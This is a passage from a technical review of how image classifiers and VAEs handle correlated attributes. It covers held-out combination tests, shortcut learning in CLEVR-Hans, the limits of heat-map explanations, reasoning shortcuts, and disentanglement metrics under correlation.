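Pretrained networks could be different, since they may already have a suitable representation. The researchers tested CLIP, DINOv2 and two others by estimating the separate vectors from two combinations per value and using them to classify the remaining combinations. In every dataset, the best network exceeded 90% on at least one attribute, but none was perfect. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. On MPI3D's photographs, all the networks were nearly perfect on colour and worse on shape.

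### Withholding whole blocks

Holding out pairs of values requires many training runs when a dataset has many attributes, because each pair needs its own run. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) withhold whole blocks of combinations at once in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, so that one run tests all the attributes. They trained over 5,000 networks using the two methods, on datasets that included dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D and a version of CLEVR with three object sizes.

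The method reserves some values of each attribute and allows at most *c* reserved values in any training image. For example, the reserved values in CLEVR might be cylinder, large, metal and yellow. With *c* = 1, the training set can include a small red rubber cylinder or a large red rubber cube, but not a large cylinder, a metal cylinder or a yellow cylinder. All combinations with two or more reserved values go into the test set. With *c* = 3, only the large yellow metal cylinder is missing from the training set. In practice, the researchers reserve more values as *c* rises so that the test set doesn't become tiny.

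An answer counts as correct only if the network gets the shape, size, material and colour all right. The networks in this table scored almost exactly 100% on familiar combinations of CLEVR's attributes. On new ones they scored as follows:

| Network | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 24.7% | 45.5% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 39.4% | 55.8% | 78.6% |
| ResNet-152, pretrained on ImageNet | 16.1% | 36.8% | 56.0% |
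| A separate ResNet-18 for each attribute | 54.0% | 78.5% | 94.7% |

A prediction counts as correct only if all four attributes are right, so a network can score low overall while being fairly accurate on each one. If the errors were independent, a score of 24.7% would correspond to about 70% accuracy per attribute. Random guessing would get all four right less than 1% of the time.

Accuracy rises steeply with *c*, so a claim that a network "generalises to new combinations" means little unless we know how new the combinations are. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most networks were almost perfect for *c* = 2 and above but struggled at *c* = 1. Camposampiero and colleagues attribute the effect of *c* entirely to the similarity between training and test images, because they aimed to keep the size and variety of the training set fixed. For CLEVR, though, the variety was only roughly fixed. By the thresholds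 they list, the training set contains 88 of the 144 combinations at *c* = 1, 93 at *c* = 2 and 116 at *c* = 3. Some of the improvement between *c* = 2 and *c* = 3 could therefore come from the greater variety.

Training for up to 240 times as many steps made no real difference in the pairwise tests, but changing the architecture did. Using a separate network for each attribute worked best overall but requires several times as many parameters. A smaller design, which gives each attribute its own first layer and shares the rest of the network, scored 54.3% on CLEVR at *c* = 1, with at most 16% more parameters than a single ResNet-18.

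Camposampiero and colleagues found that pretrained networks did worse than those trained from scratch, whereas Uselis and colleagues found that pretraining helped. The results differ most likely because Camposampiero and colleagues went on training the whole network on the restricted images, while Uselis and colleagues froze it and trained only a small classifier on top. Further training may overwrite a useful representation with one that fits the new correlations. Uselis and colleagues also chose their networks by accuracy on the test images. In the pairwise tests of Camposampiero and colleagues, networks chosen that way scored about nine points higher than networks chosen by accuracy on familiar combinations, so the scores in the (n, k) experiments are probably somewhat higher than a researcher could expect in practice.

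### Does failure mean that the representation is entangled?

The CoGenT experiment doesn't establish Johnson and colleagues' conclusion that their models "do not learn representations that properly disentangle object attributes". The models took image features from a frozen ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet, so training on condition A could not change how that network represented a red cube. The models could learn about the colours of cubes only in their later layers, which combine the image features with the question and choose an answer. Those layers may have formed entangled representations, but the test measured only the answers.

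A network can fail on new combinations even when its representation is perfectly disentangled. Suppose the first coordinate of the representation is −1 for cubes and +1 for cylinders, and the second is −2 for blue and +2 for red. In training, all cubes are blue and all cylinders are red. A linear classifier with no constant term is trained to predict shape by gradient descent, starting from zero weights. It gives the second coordinate twice the weight of the first, because that coordinate is twice as large in every example. For a red cube, its score is proportional to 1 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 3, so it predicts "cylinder" with high confidence. The error comes entirely from the readout, the part of the network that turns the representation into an answer.

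Similarly, in the middle range of the (n, k) experiments, a probe could read both attributes perfectly from networks that still got 20% to 40% of new combinations wrong. The pretrained networks provide even clearer evidence because their representations stayed fixed. On the irregular outlines, a linear classifier on top of a large DINO network scored 68% on new combinations after training on a quarter of all combinations, and 86% after training on 93%. Only the readout had changed, although the smaller set of combinations left for testing may also have been easier or harder.

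Giving each attribute its own network doesn't prevent failure either. The separate networks for CLEVR's attributes share no representation, yet at *c* = 1 they got all four attributes right only 54% of the time. If every cylinder in training is rubber, a network trained only to name the shape can still use the material as a clue.

Camposampiero and colleagues also point out that a network can entangle two attributes and still pass their test when *c* is 2 or more, so passing does not prove that it represents each attribute separately. A network might represent "small cube" as a single unit, with no separate code for size or shape. If it has seen small cubes in other colours, it can name the shape and size of a small cube in a new colour. At *c* = 1, the test also withholds pairs of values, and this strategy doesn't work for the withheld pairs.

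A network could score perfectly at *c* = 1 without representing each attribute in its own coordinate. For example, if one coordinate is the sum of the shape and colour values and another is their difference, a linear readout can recover both attributes for any combination, even though changing the colour changes both coordinates.

To find out whether the representation or the readout caused a failure, a researcher can freeze the representation and train a new readout on images covering every combination. If accuracy recovers on the combinations missing from the original training set, the representation contained the information and the old readout failed to use it. If it doesn't, the representation either lacks the information or holds it in a form that the new readout can't use.

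## Can explanations reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong attribute?

The tests described so far detect a shortcut by changing the images and checking the score. Explanation methods are meant to find it in the trained network, by estimating how much each part of the input contributed to an answer. For an image classifier, this usually produces a heat map of the most important regions. A heat map can expose a network that relies on a coloured patch in the corner, but it can't show whether a network that responds to a grey cube is using "grey" or "cube", because both occupy the same pixels. An explanation that names attributes can separate the two, but only if each name corresponds to the attribute it is supposed to describe.

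### A cube that is always grey

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built CLEVR-Hans to study this problem. Its three-class version, CLEVR-Hans3, sorts CLEVR scenes by the objects in them:

| Class | Rule | Shortcut in training and validation images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
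| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

In the test images, the large cube can be any colour and the small sphere can be metal or rubber. Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images. No image contains the full combination that defines another class, so the rules "large cube and large cylinder" and "large grey cube and large cylinder" fit the training images equally well.

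An ordinary network, a shortened ResNet-34, scored 99.6% on the validation images and 70.3% on the test images. Most of its errors were on class 1. CLEVR has eight colours, so about one test cube in eight is grey. A network that recognised class 1 only when the cube was grey, and made no other mistakes, would score (12.5 + 100 + 100)/3 = 70.8%, close to the observed 70.3%. The sphere's material caused few errors, which fits the earlier finding that networks tend to favour colour.

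Heat maps were little help in showing that a classifier relied on the wrong attribute. Stammer and colleagues show this with coloured handwritten digits, on which a simple network scored 100% in training and 23% in testing. The network labelled one zero as a nine because the zero had the same colour as the nines in the training set. The heat map highlighted the digit, as it should for a network that relies on shape, so it did not reveal that the network was using colour.

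The team then tried to correct the CLEVR-Hans network by supplying masks of the objects that matter for each class and penalising any difference between the network's heat maps and the masks. The heat maps became more focused on the right objects, but test accuracy rose only to 70.8%. The correction helped more on CLEVR-Hans7, which has seven classes, four of them with shortcuts. Accuracy there rose from 84.5% to 89.3%, presumably because some of the errors came from relying on the wrong objects.

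### Does a better heat map mean a better network?

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* found that correcting the heat maps brought only small gains, even when the shortcut was well away from the object. It used the clothing images described earlier, where the shortcut is a coloured patch, a background or a tint over the whole image. The fact that colour and shape share the same pixels in CLEVR-Hans may therefore not be the only reason why correcting the heat maps had little effect there.

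The researchers trained networks with the loss

*L* = *L*(classification) + *λL*(guidance),

where *λ* sets the strength of the guidance. They compared four kinds. Two constrain the heat map, either by penalising importance outside the clothing item or by rewarding a match with the item's outline. The others change the training images: one adds copies that show only the item, and the other covers the item and trains the network to be uncertain.

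Constraining the heat maps made them more plausible, meaning closer to what a person would expect. The share of importance on the clothing item rose by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on test images with random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points on average, while training on copies that show only the item raised it by up to 4.8 points. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose *λ* by accuracy on those same test images.

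Each network was also tested on images that contained only the item or only the shortcut. The item-only copies shifted reliance towards the item most consistently, especially for patches and for strongly correlated backgrounds. The heat-map constraints had smaller and less consistent effects. So networks with more plausible explanations mostly did not show a matching change in behaviour.

None of the methods helped much with tints. A tint covers the clothing item too, so cutting out the background does not remove it. As with the grey cube, a heat map can lie entirely on the item even if the network relies only on the tint.

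A plausible heat map can also be less faithful to the network. To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced pixels with a neutral value in order of their supposed importance. If the heat map is right, removing the most important pixels first should change the answer quickly, and removing the least important first should leave it unchanged for longer. In one case, where a patch matched the class 95% of the time, combining all four kinds of guidance improved the ResNet-18's accuracy and made it rely more on the item. Its heat maps also moved towards the item, but they became less faithful. The researchers interpreted this to mean that the heat maps had shifted towards the item more than the network's behaviour had.

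Heat maps from an uncorrected network can be highly faithful because they highlight the patch the network relies on, which makes them useful for finding the shortcut. Training a network to produce better-looking heat maps may stop them from highlighting the patch while the network still partly relies on it.

### Explanations that name attributes

Stammer and colleagues' other model first turns the image into a table. A module called Slot Attention separates the objects and predicts each one's size, shape, material, colour and position. A second network, a Set Transformer, then classifies the scene from the table alone. Because "grey" and "cube" are now separate entries, an explanation can give each its own importance. The team used a method called integrated gradients, which here calculates the importance of entry *zⱼ* as

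*eⱼ* = *zⱼ* ∫₀¹ ∂*g*(*αz*)/∂*zⱼ* d*α*,

where *g* is the network's score for a class and *α* takes the table gradually from all zeros to its actual values. If the score were simply 2 × grey + 1 × cube, a grey cube would get an importance of 2 for its colour and 1 for its shape. A heat map would show only a bright cube.

For feedback, the researchers marked the entries that each class rule mentions and added the squared difference between these marks and the importances to the loss. The results on CLEVR-Hans3 were:

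| Model | Validation (with shortcuts) | Test (without) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary network, heat maps corrected | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Attribute table | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Attribute table, with feedback | 100.0% | 91.3% |

The attribute table did not prevent the shortcut. Without feedback, the model still lost 17 points between validation and test, and its explanations showed that it was using the misleading attributes. Someone who knew the class rules could have spotted the problem by reading the explanations.

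The improvement to 91.3% depended on a pretrained attribute extractor and on feedback from a simulated user who knew the true rules. Stammer and colleagues had trained the extractor on the original CLEVR images, with labels for every object. Colour and shape are independent in those images, so the extractor learned to tell them apart before the model was trained on data with the grey-cube shortcut. The result therefore shows that a model can largely adopt a rule when someone states it in terms of attributes the extractor already distinguishes, but not that a person would have found the rule or noticed the shortcut unaided.

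The team also tried much simpler feedback, telling the model never to use the colour grey. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes are equally large, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. Results varied widely over the five runs, but the model could have come to rely more on the metal sphere once it was barred from using grey, so removing one shortcut does not guarantee that a model will use the intended rule.

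### Rules, labels and counterexamples

Later models have scored much higher on CLEVR-Hans3, partly because they received different kinds of help. In *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning*, Shindo, Dhami and Kersting (2021) gave their system the true class rules as logic programs, and it reached 98.4% on the test images. Its attribute extractor had also trained on labelled CLEVR images. The system did not have to learn the rules, so it could not learn a shortcut instead, and its score mainly measures how well it recognised the objects. It scored 92.2% on CLEVR-Hans7.

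Systems that learn explicit rules from examples also do well. *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning* (Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel, 2026) lists two with test scores of 97.5% and 97.4%, both of which had attribute labels for all the training images. The paper's own system, which combines a rule learner with an extractor that needs fewer labels, scored 98.4% with labels for 15% of the images and 97.0% with 5%.

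With labels for only 1% of the images, or 90 images, the system averaged 71.2%, with a standard deviation of 18 points over five runs. The ordinary network had a similar score, 70.3%, but for a different reason. It scored nearly 100% when the shortcut was present, whereas this system scored only 72.8% on its training images because it had not learned to recognise the attributes well enough to use any rule, right or wrong. The test score alone would therefore have been misleading about the cause of the errors.

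Tiwari and colleagues credit their system's robustness to the separation between recognising attributes and reasoning about them. But separation can't be enough on its own, because Stammer and colleagues' model also had a separately trained extractor and still learned the shortcut. The type of reasoner probably matters too. "Large cube and large cylinder" is shorter than "large grey cube and large cylinder", so a rule learner biased towards short rules will leave out the colour. That bias suits CLEVR-Hans, whose shortcuts add an unnecessary condition to the true rule, but it would have produced the wrong answer if the true rule had required a grey cube.

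A few counterexamples can help a classifier as much as feedback on explanations. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on attribute-like codes extracted by another model from ordinary CLEVR images. Their system uses one network to select 12 codes that help the classifier and another to select 12 that mislead it. With no counterexamples, the system scored 94.2% on the CLEVR-Hans3 test images, slightly below the 95.0% of a standard nonlinear classifier that used the same codes. With 105 images free of the shortcut, the system reached 97.1%, while the standard classifier stayed at 94.8%. With 525, the scores were 98.9% and 96.1%. Selecting codes therefore seems to help a classifier learn from counterexamples, but it did not reveal the right rule without them.

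Comparisons between papers need caution because even the baselines differ greatly. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) reports 75.1% on the test images for a system that classifies new scenes by arguing from earlier cases. This is lower than the other results, but its ResNet-18 baseline scored only 59.0% on the validation images, where Stammer and colleagues' network scored 99.6%.

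### When the names are wrong

Most of these systems learned what "grey" and "cube" mean from labelled objects. A system given only class labels and a rule can learn meanings that satisfy the rule but don't match the words. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) calls this a reasoning shortcut. For example, a driving system that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights can confuse the two and still stop every time it should. It would then correctly stop for a pedestrian but wrongly explain that it stopped for a red light.

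One task in their suite, CLE4EVR, uses CLEVR-like scenes with up to ten shapes and ten colours. By default, the answer is yes if at least two objects have the same shape and the same colour. Take a small version with two objects per scene, each a red or blue cone or pyramid. The system names each object separately and then applies the rule to the names. Here are two ways it could go wrong:

| Object | Names swapped | Names merged |
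|---|---|---|
| Red cone | Red cone | Red cone |
| Blue cone | Red pyramid | Blue cone |
| Red pyramid | Blue cone | Blue cone |
| Blue pyramid | Blue pyramid | Blue pyramid |

Every answer is still correct with the swapped names, because identical objects get the same name and different objects get different names. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign four different names to the four types of object. All 24 give perfect answers, but only one is the intended naming. Adding more scenes with yes/no labels would never show which one that is.

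With the merged names, the system would wrongly answer yes for a scene with a blue cone and a red pyramid. But if no training scene contains that pair, the error doesn't increase the training loss. Allowing these two types to share a name adds 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 solutions, for a total of 48.

Bortolotti and colleagues state that when training covers all colours and shapes, the only remaining shortcut is to attribute one object's properties to the other. This appears to be an oversight, because the default rule depends only on whether objects match, so swapping the words "red" and "blue" everywhere never changes an answer.

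The suite scores the answers and the names separately using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. It also measures collapse, which is 1 − *p*/*m* if the system uses only *p* of the *m* possible names. In the example, the swapped system names half the object types wrongly but has a collapse of 0 because it uses all four names. The merged system names one type in four wrongly and has a collapse of 0.25. Collapse alone would not reveal the swap, and accuracy on the training scenes would reveal neither fault.

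The published model results are for other tasks in the suite, where a model can be much better at predicting answers than at identifying the digits, shapes or colours they depend on. DeepProbLog, a system that combines a neural network with logical rules, learned to add pairs of handwritten digits from a restricted set of sums. Its F1 was 0.94 for the sums but 0.06 for the digits. In a task about patterns of coloured shapes, it scored 0.87 for the answers and 0.25 for the shapes and colours.

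Mislabeled concepts matter most when the rules change. In a set of rendered traffic scenes, DeepProbLog's F1 for choosing the permitted actions fell from 0.80 under the original rules to 0.62 under rules that let an emergency vehicle cross red lights. A system that confuses pedestrians with red lights can choose wrongly under the new rules, which treat the two differently.

Researchers can check for this risk before training. The suite's counting program, countrss, counts the ways of reinterpreting the concepts that would still give every training example the right label. For a rule that labels three bits by whether an odd number of them are 1, the count is 24, including the intended interpretation, when the training set covers all eight inputs. This matches the six possible orders of the bits multiplied by the four ways to flip an even number of them. With a single training example, the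 count rises to 192.

Bortolotti and colleagues consider labels for the concepts themselves the only generally reliable remedy, though a few labels may not be enough. In the task with coloured shapes, a model that received 20 labelled examples had the highest concept F1 of the five models tested, but it was only 0.59.

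## Does training without labels separate correlated attributes?

Labelling every attribute in every image is expensive, so researchers have long hoped that networks could learn to separate the attributes from the images alone. Some methods nearly do this on synthetic images with independent attributes, but they tend to mix two attributes in the representation when those attributes are strongly correlated. Contrastive learning, a different way of training without labels, can fail to represent an attribute at all, even one that is independent of all the others.

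### One coordinate per attribute

Much of this work uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. An encoder turns an image *x* into a short vector *z*, with some random noise, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from *z*. Training maximises

E[log *p*(*x* | *z*)] − *β* KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it keeps the encoder's output *q*(*z* | *x*) close to the prior *p*(*z*), a fixed distribution in which the coordinates of *z* are independent. An ordinary VAE has *β* = 1. *β*-VAE uses a larger value, and other variants add a separate penalty for dependence between coordinates.

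Independent coordinates are meant to represent one independent attribute each, but the training objective doesn't guarantee this. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent standard normal variables, so are (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2, and a model can fit the images equally well with either pair. Träuble and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem by Francesco Locatello and others that generalises this example. In practice, the design of the networks often favours coordinates that match the attributes, but the evidence for this came mostly from datasets such as dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, whose attributes are independent by construction.

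### Correlating one pair

Träuble and colleagues tested the same methods on correlated data. In each dataset they correlated one pair of attributes with the Gaussian band described earlier, where a smaller *σ* means a stronger correlation. For each setting they trained 180 models, using six kinds of VAE, six penalty strengths and five random starts. They trained 4,260 models in total, 2,880 of them on single images without labels.

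To measure how much two attributes share coordinates, they trained decision trees to predict each attribute from the ten coordinates of *z* and recorded how important each coordinate was. They then looked for the highest threshold at which the importances above it still linked the two attributes. If one coordinate has an importance of 0.6 for size and 0.4 for viewing angle, and nothing else links them, the entanglement score of the pair is 0.4. The average scores were:

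| Dataset and pair | *σ* = 0.2 | *σ* = 0.4 | *σ* = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D: median of other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites: median of other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of the robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
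| MPI3D: median of other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On Shapes3D, the strongest correlation raised the correlated pair's score almost fivefold and barely changed the other pairs' scores. The effect was much smaller on dSprites and MPI3D, where models separated the attributes less well even without the correlation, so there was less separation to lose.

Standard disentanglement scores for the whole representation showed no clear trend with *σ*. This is partly due to averaging, since only one of the 15 pairs formed by Shapes3D's six attributes was correlated. But when the researchers recalculated the scores for the two correlated attributes alone, only DCI clearly showed the problem. DCI also relies on how important each coordinate is for predicting each attribute, and it is high when each coordinate matters for only one attribute.

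### Why a good fit requires mixing

Träuble and colleagues also proved that the objective rewards mixing. If the prior makes the coordinates independent but the attributes *c* are dependent in the data, the model can match the distribution of the images exactly only if its representation is entangled.

In a disentangled model, each attribute depends on its own coordinate. The coordinates are independent under the prior, so the attributes of the images that the model generates are independent too. A disentangled model of the cubes and spheres would generate as many blue cubes as red ones, although blue cubes make up only 2.5% of the data. If the images reveal the attributes fully, the model's average log-likelihood falls short of the best possible value by

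KL(*p*\*(*c*) ‖ *p*_θ(*c*)),

where *p*\*(*c*) is the distribution of the attributes in the data and *p*_θ(*c*) is their distribution in the generated images. This is zero only if the two distributions are the same, which they can't be if only one of them has independent attributes.

An entangled model can avoid the loss. If two normally distributed attributes each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their sum has variance 3.8, their difference has variance 0.2, and the sum and difference are independent. A model that uses one coordinate for the sum and another for the difference therefore fits both the data and the prior. Similarly, in the models trained on strongly correlated Shapes3D images, one coordinate followed the line along which size and angle rose together, and another captured departures from that line.

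The proposition doesn't quantify the pressure to mix correlated attributes, but a disentangled model's shortfall is at least the mutual information between them. For size and viewing angle in Shapes3D, that is about 0.7 bits per image at *σ* = 0.2 and only about 0.03 bits at *σ* = 0.7. Mixing weakly correlated attributes would therefore have gained almost nothing, which may be why the models kept them largely separate.

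Locatello's theorem applies to independent attributes, where the likelihood is the same for disentangled and entangled models, so the design of the network can determine which is learned. This proposition applies to correlated attributes, where entangled models have a higher likelihood.

### Mixed coordinates can still handle new combinations

A model that mixes size and angle can still generalise to combinations it has never seen. Träuble and colleagues tested one such model on images of objects whose combinations of size and angle had effectively zero probability in training, and it reconstructed them well. When the researchers drew lines through the codes of training images with the same size or the same angle, the lines formed a slanted grid, and the codes of the new images extended it. They show similar grids for four more models. They selected these examples from the models with the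 best DCI scores, so the examples show that such generalisation is possible but not how common it is.

The result is compatible with the proposition. For a large object at a small angle, the sum of size and angle is ordinary but their difference is extreme, and a decoder that has learned how the difference affects an image may be able to extrapolate. The supervised tests of held-out combinations also showed that entanglement and failure on new combinations do not always occur together.

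Träuble and colleagues give three reasons for a model to separate attributes that really are correlated, such as height and foot length. They acknowledge that tall people tend to have long feet, and that a model that ignores this describes the population less accurately. But first, the correlation may differ in another population, and a model that separates the attributes should cope better with the change. Second, people may want to vary one attribute and keep the other fixed, for example to generate a picture of the same person with longer feet. Third, in decisions about people, a protected attribute such as sex should not influence the outcome through another attribute that correlates with it. In their experiments, a measure of unfairness rose with the strength of the correlation.

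Models that mixed the two attributes could still reconstruct images far outside the training data, which weakens the argument about changing populations. The argument about control is stronger, because changing either mixed coordinate changes both attributes. Separate coordinates solve only part of the fairness problem, because a coordinate that encodes only foot length still gives evidence of height if the two are correlated in the people concerned.

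### A few labels, or pairs of images

Labeling a few images makes it possible to untangle the two coordinates after training. Träuble and colleagues used the labels to find the two coordinates that mattered most for size and angle, fitted a linear regression from those coordinates to the two attributes, and replaced the coordinates with its predictions. With 100 labels, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it fell only slightly further, to 0.15. Linear regression works here because a linear function can recover two quantities from their sum and difference.

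It failed when the mixture spread over more than two coordinates or when an attribute had no natural order, such as colour. For those cases the researchers used a small neural network and 1,000 labels. This reduced the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and angle only from 0.25 to 0.20. They drew the labelled images from a distribution with independent attributes, so these included counterexamples to the correlation.

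Training on pairs of images worked better and needed no labels. The two images in a pair differed in one attribute, but the model received no information about which one. The method compared the codes of the two images, treated the coordinate that differed most as the one that had changed, and averaged the others across the pair. This often produced a perfect DCI score, even at *σ* = 0.2.

Training on these pairs worked even though they obeyed the correlation. When the size changed, its new value came from the sizes that usually occur at that angle, so the change was often tiny. The pairs help because a change in size alone alters both the sum and the difference of size and angle, but only one coordinate of a disentangled code. A renderer can easily produce such pairs, and neighbouring frames of a video may approximate them. For many attributes of people, though, no one can collect them,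 because a photographer can't change a person's age and leave everything else the same.

### Conditional independence

The VAE variants fail on correlated data because they are trained to make the coordinates independent when the attributes are not. Funke and Vicol show that requiring independence causes problems even when every image is fully labelled. In the cube and sphere example, shape and colour share 0.71 bits of information. If one part of the representation fully encodes shape and another fully encodes colour, those parts must also share at least 0.71 bits. Forcing them to share nothing destroys information about at least one attribute.

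They propose requiring independence only among images that have the same value of an attribute. With *zᵢ* as the part of the representation for attribute *sᵢ*, and *z*₋ᵢ as all the other parts, the objective is to minimise

Σ [ *L*(*ŝᵢ*, *sᵢ*) + *I*(*zᵢ*; *z*₋ᵢ | *sᵢ*) ],

where *L* is the error in predicting the attribute and *I* is mutual information. Among cubes, the part for shape must carry no information about the part for colour, so it has to look the same for red cubes and blue ones. The two parts can still be correlated across the whole dataset.

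Funke and Vicol compared three objectives on a problem they could solve exactly, in which a linear model estimates two attributes from noisy measurements of each. The attributes had a correlation of 0.8 in training. The models explained these shares of the attributes' variance:

| Objective | Correlation 0.8 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| With plain independence | 69.8% | 65.0% |
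| With conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The model with no independence term estimated each attribute as 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other one. Borrowing from the other measurement compensates for noise as long as the correlation lasts. Conditional independence gives up one percentage point in training to avoid a loss of more than four when the correlation disappears. (The scores fit a noise variance of 0.1, not the 0.01 that the paper prints.)

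The image experiments approximated the conditional term by swapping parts of the representation between images with the same value of an attribute. A second network was trained to distinguish the swapped representations from the real ones, and the encoder was trained to make them indistinguishable. On celebrity photographs selected so that most men smiled and most women did not, the network trained only on prediction error failed on 49% of the men who were not smiling, compared with 25% for the network also trained for conditional independence.

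The method needs attribute labels for at least some images, works only for discrete attributes, and requires someone to decide in advance which correlations to ignore. It therefore shows what kind of independence to aim for, but not how to achieve it from images alone.

### Factorised support

In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) propose a requirement that is weaker than independence and needs no labels. They assume only that every combination of attribute values is possible, however unlikely. Cows, for example, are rare on sand but can stand there. The set of possible combinations, called the support, is then a full rectangle, and the representation's support should be one too.

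To enforce this, the method takes a batch of images and forms every combination of the values that two coordinates take in it. It finds the combination that lies farthest from any real image's code and penalises that distance. Summed over all pairs of coordinates, the penalty is

*D* = Σᵢ<ⱼ max₍ₐ,ᵦ₎ min₍ₙ₎ ‖(*a*, *b*) − (*zᵢ*⁽ⁿ⁾, *zⱼ*⁽ⁿ⁾)‖,

where *a* and *b* are any values of coordinates *i* and *j* in the batch and *n* runs over its images. Training adds *γD* to the usual reconstruction error, with or without the *β* term, and *γ* sets its strength.

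The sum-and-difference code violates this requirement. If size and angle both run from 0 to 1, their sum can be 2 and their difference can be 1, but never in the same image. The possible codes form a diamond, and the penalty on the empty corners around it pushes the model towards separate coordinates for size and angle.

Roth and colleagues trained models with up to three correlated pairs at *σ* = 0.1, and in another setting correlated one attribute with all the others at *σ* = 0.2. They measured DCI on test images with independent attributes. These are median scores, multiplied by 100, without and with the support penalty:

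| Dataset | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | One attribute with all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, *β*-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Shapes3D, with penalty | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 | 63.5 |
| dSprites, *β*-VAE | 32.2 | 9.5 | 7.5 | – | 11.4 |
| dSprites, with penalty | 49.9 | 19.7 | 17.3 | – | 15.8 |
| MPI3D, *β*-VAE | 25.6 | 20.5 | 23.6 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
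| MPI3D, with penalty | 32.8 | 28.4 | 28.0 | 14.3 | 16.1 |

The penalty helped in every setting, including those without correlation. On Shapes3D, however, the score with the penalty still fell from 91.2 to 47.9 as the number of correlated pairs rose to three.

One likely reason is that a finite dataset may not contain the combinations that the method assumes are possible. At *σ* = 0.1, a pair of values half the range away from the line has only about four millionths of the weight of a pair on it, so the sampled pairs fill a narrow stripe instead of a square. Codes that measure position along and across the stripe form something close to a rectangle, so the penalty could even favour these mixed coordinates, which it is meant to prevent.

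Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, use the same assumption differently. Their method combines some coordinates of one image's code with the remaining coordinates of another's, decodes the result, and uses a pretrained image generator to assess whether the decoded image looks realistic. A second loss term trains the encoder to recover the combined code from that image. They report a higher DCI than the earlier disentanglement methods they tested. The method relies on rare combinations being rated as realistic, which might not happen if the generator was trained on strongly correlated images.

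### Measuring separation when attributes are correlated

Many disentanglement scores assume independent attributes, so they can give a perfect representation a low score. For example, the mutual information gap (MIG) takes the two coordinates with the most information about an attribute and divides the difference between their information by the attribute's entropy. Suppose *z*₁ is exactly the shape and *z*₂ exactly the colour of the cubes and spheres. Then *z*₁ has one bit of information about shape, but *z*₂ has 0.71 bits because shape and colour are correlated, so the score is only 0.29 out of 1.

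Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, replace such gaps with two ratios:

minimality = *I*(*zⱼ*; *yᵢ*) / *I*(*zⱼ*; *x*) and sufficiency = *I*(*yᵢ*; *zⱼ*) / *I*(*yᵢ*; *x*).

Minimality is the share of a coordinate's information that concerns its attribute *yᵢ*, and sufficiency is the share of the attribute's information that the coordinate captures. The overall scores are averages over the best match for each coordinate or attribute. In the example, both scores are 1, as they should be.

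In another experiment, 36 encoders were trained on each of dSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D to check which scores predicted useful behaviour. Sufficiency tracked how accurately a simple classifier could read an attribute from a single coordinate, and minimality tracked whether a coordinate stayed unchanged when other attributes changed. Both relationships held up better than those of the older scores when attributes were correlated. Calculating sufficiency and minimality requires attribute labels and sorting values into bins, and the binning becomes impractical when attributes or codes have many dimensions.

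The new scores, by contrast, can be too high on correlated data. If both coordinates encoded only shape, sufficiency would be 1 for shape and 0.71 for colour, an average of 0.86. On balanced images, the same representation would average 0.5.

Almudévar and Ortega argue that a mixed coordinate should score higher when the attributes are more dependent, because more of its content then concerns the intended attribute. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, treat a similar rise in another metric, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), as a false positive. MCC matches each coordinate to an attribute and averages the correlations of these pairs. When two attributes have a correlation of 0.95, their average correlates with each of them at 0.99. Joshi and colleagues found that MCC could reach 0.97 for a thoroughly mixed representation.

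Almudévar and Ortega think the score should measure what a coordinate reveals about images from a given dataset, while Joshi and colleagues think it should measure which attributes the encoder responds to. Balanced test images largely remove this conflict, because one attribute then no longer gives information about another. Roth and colleagues tested their models on such images.

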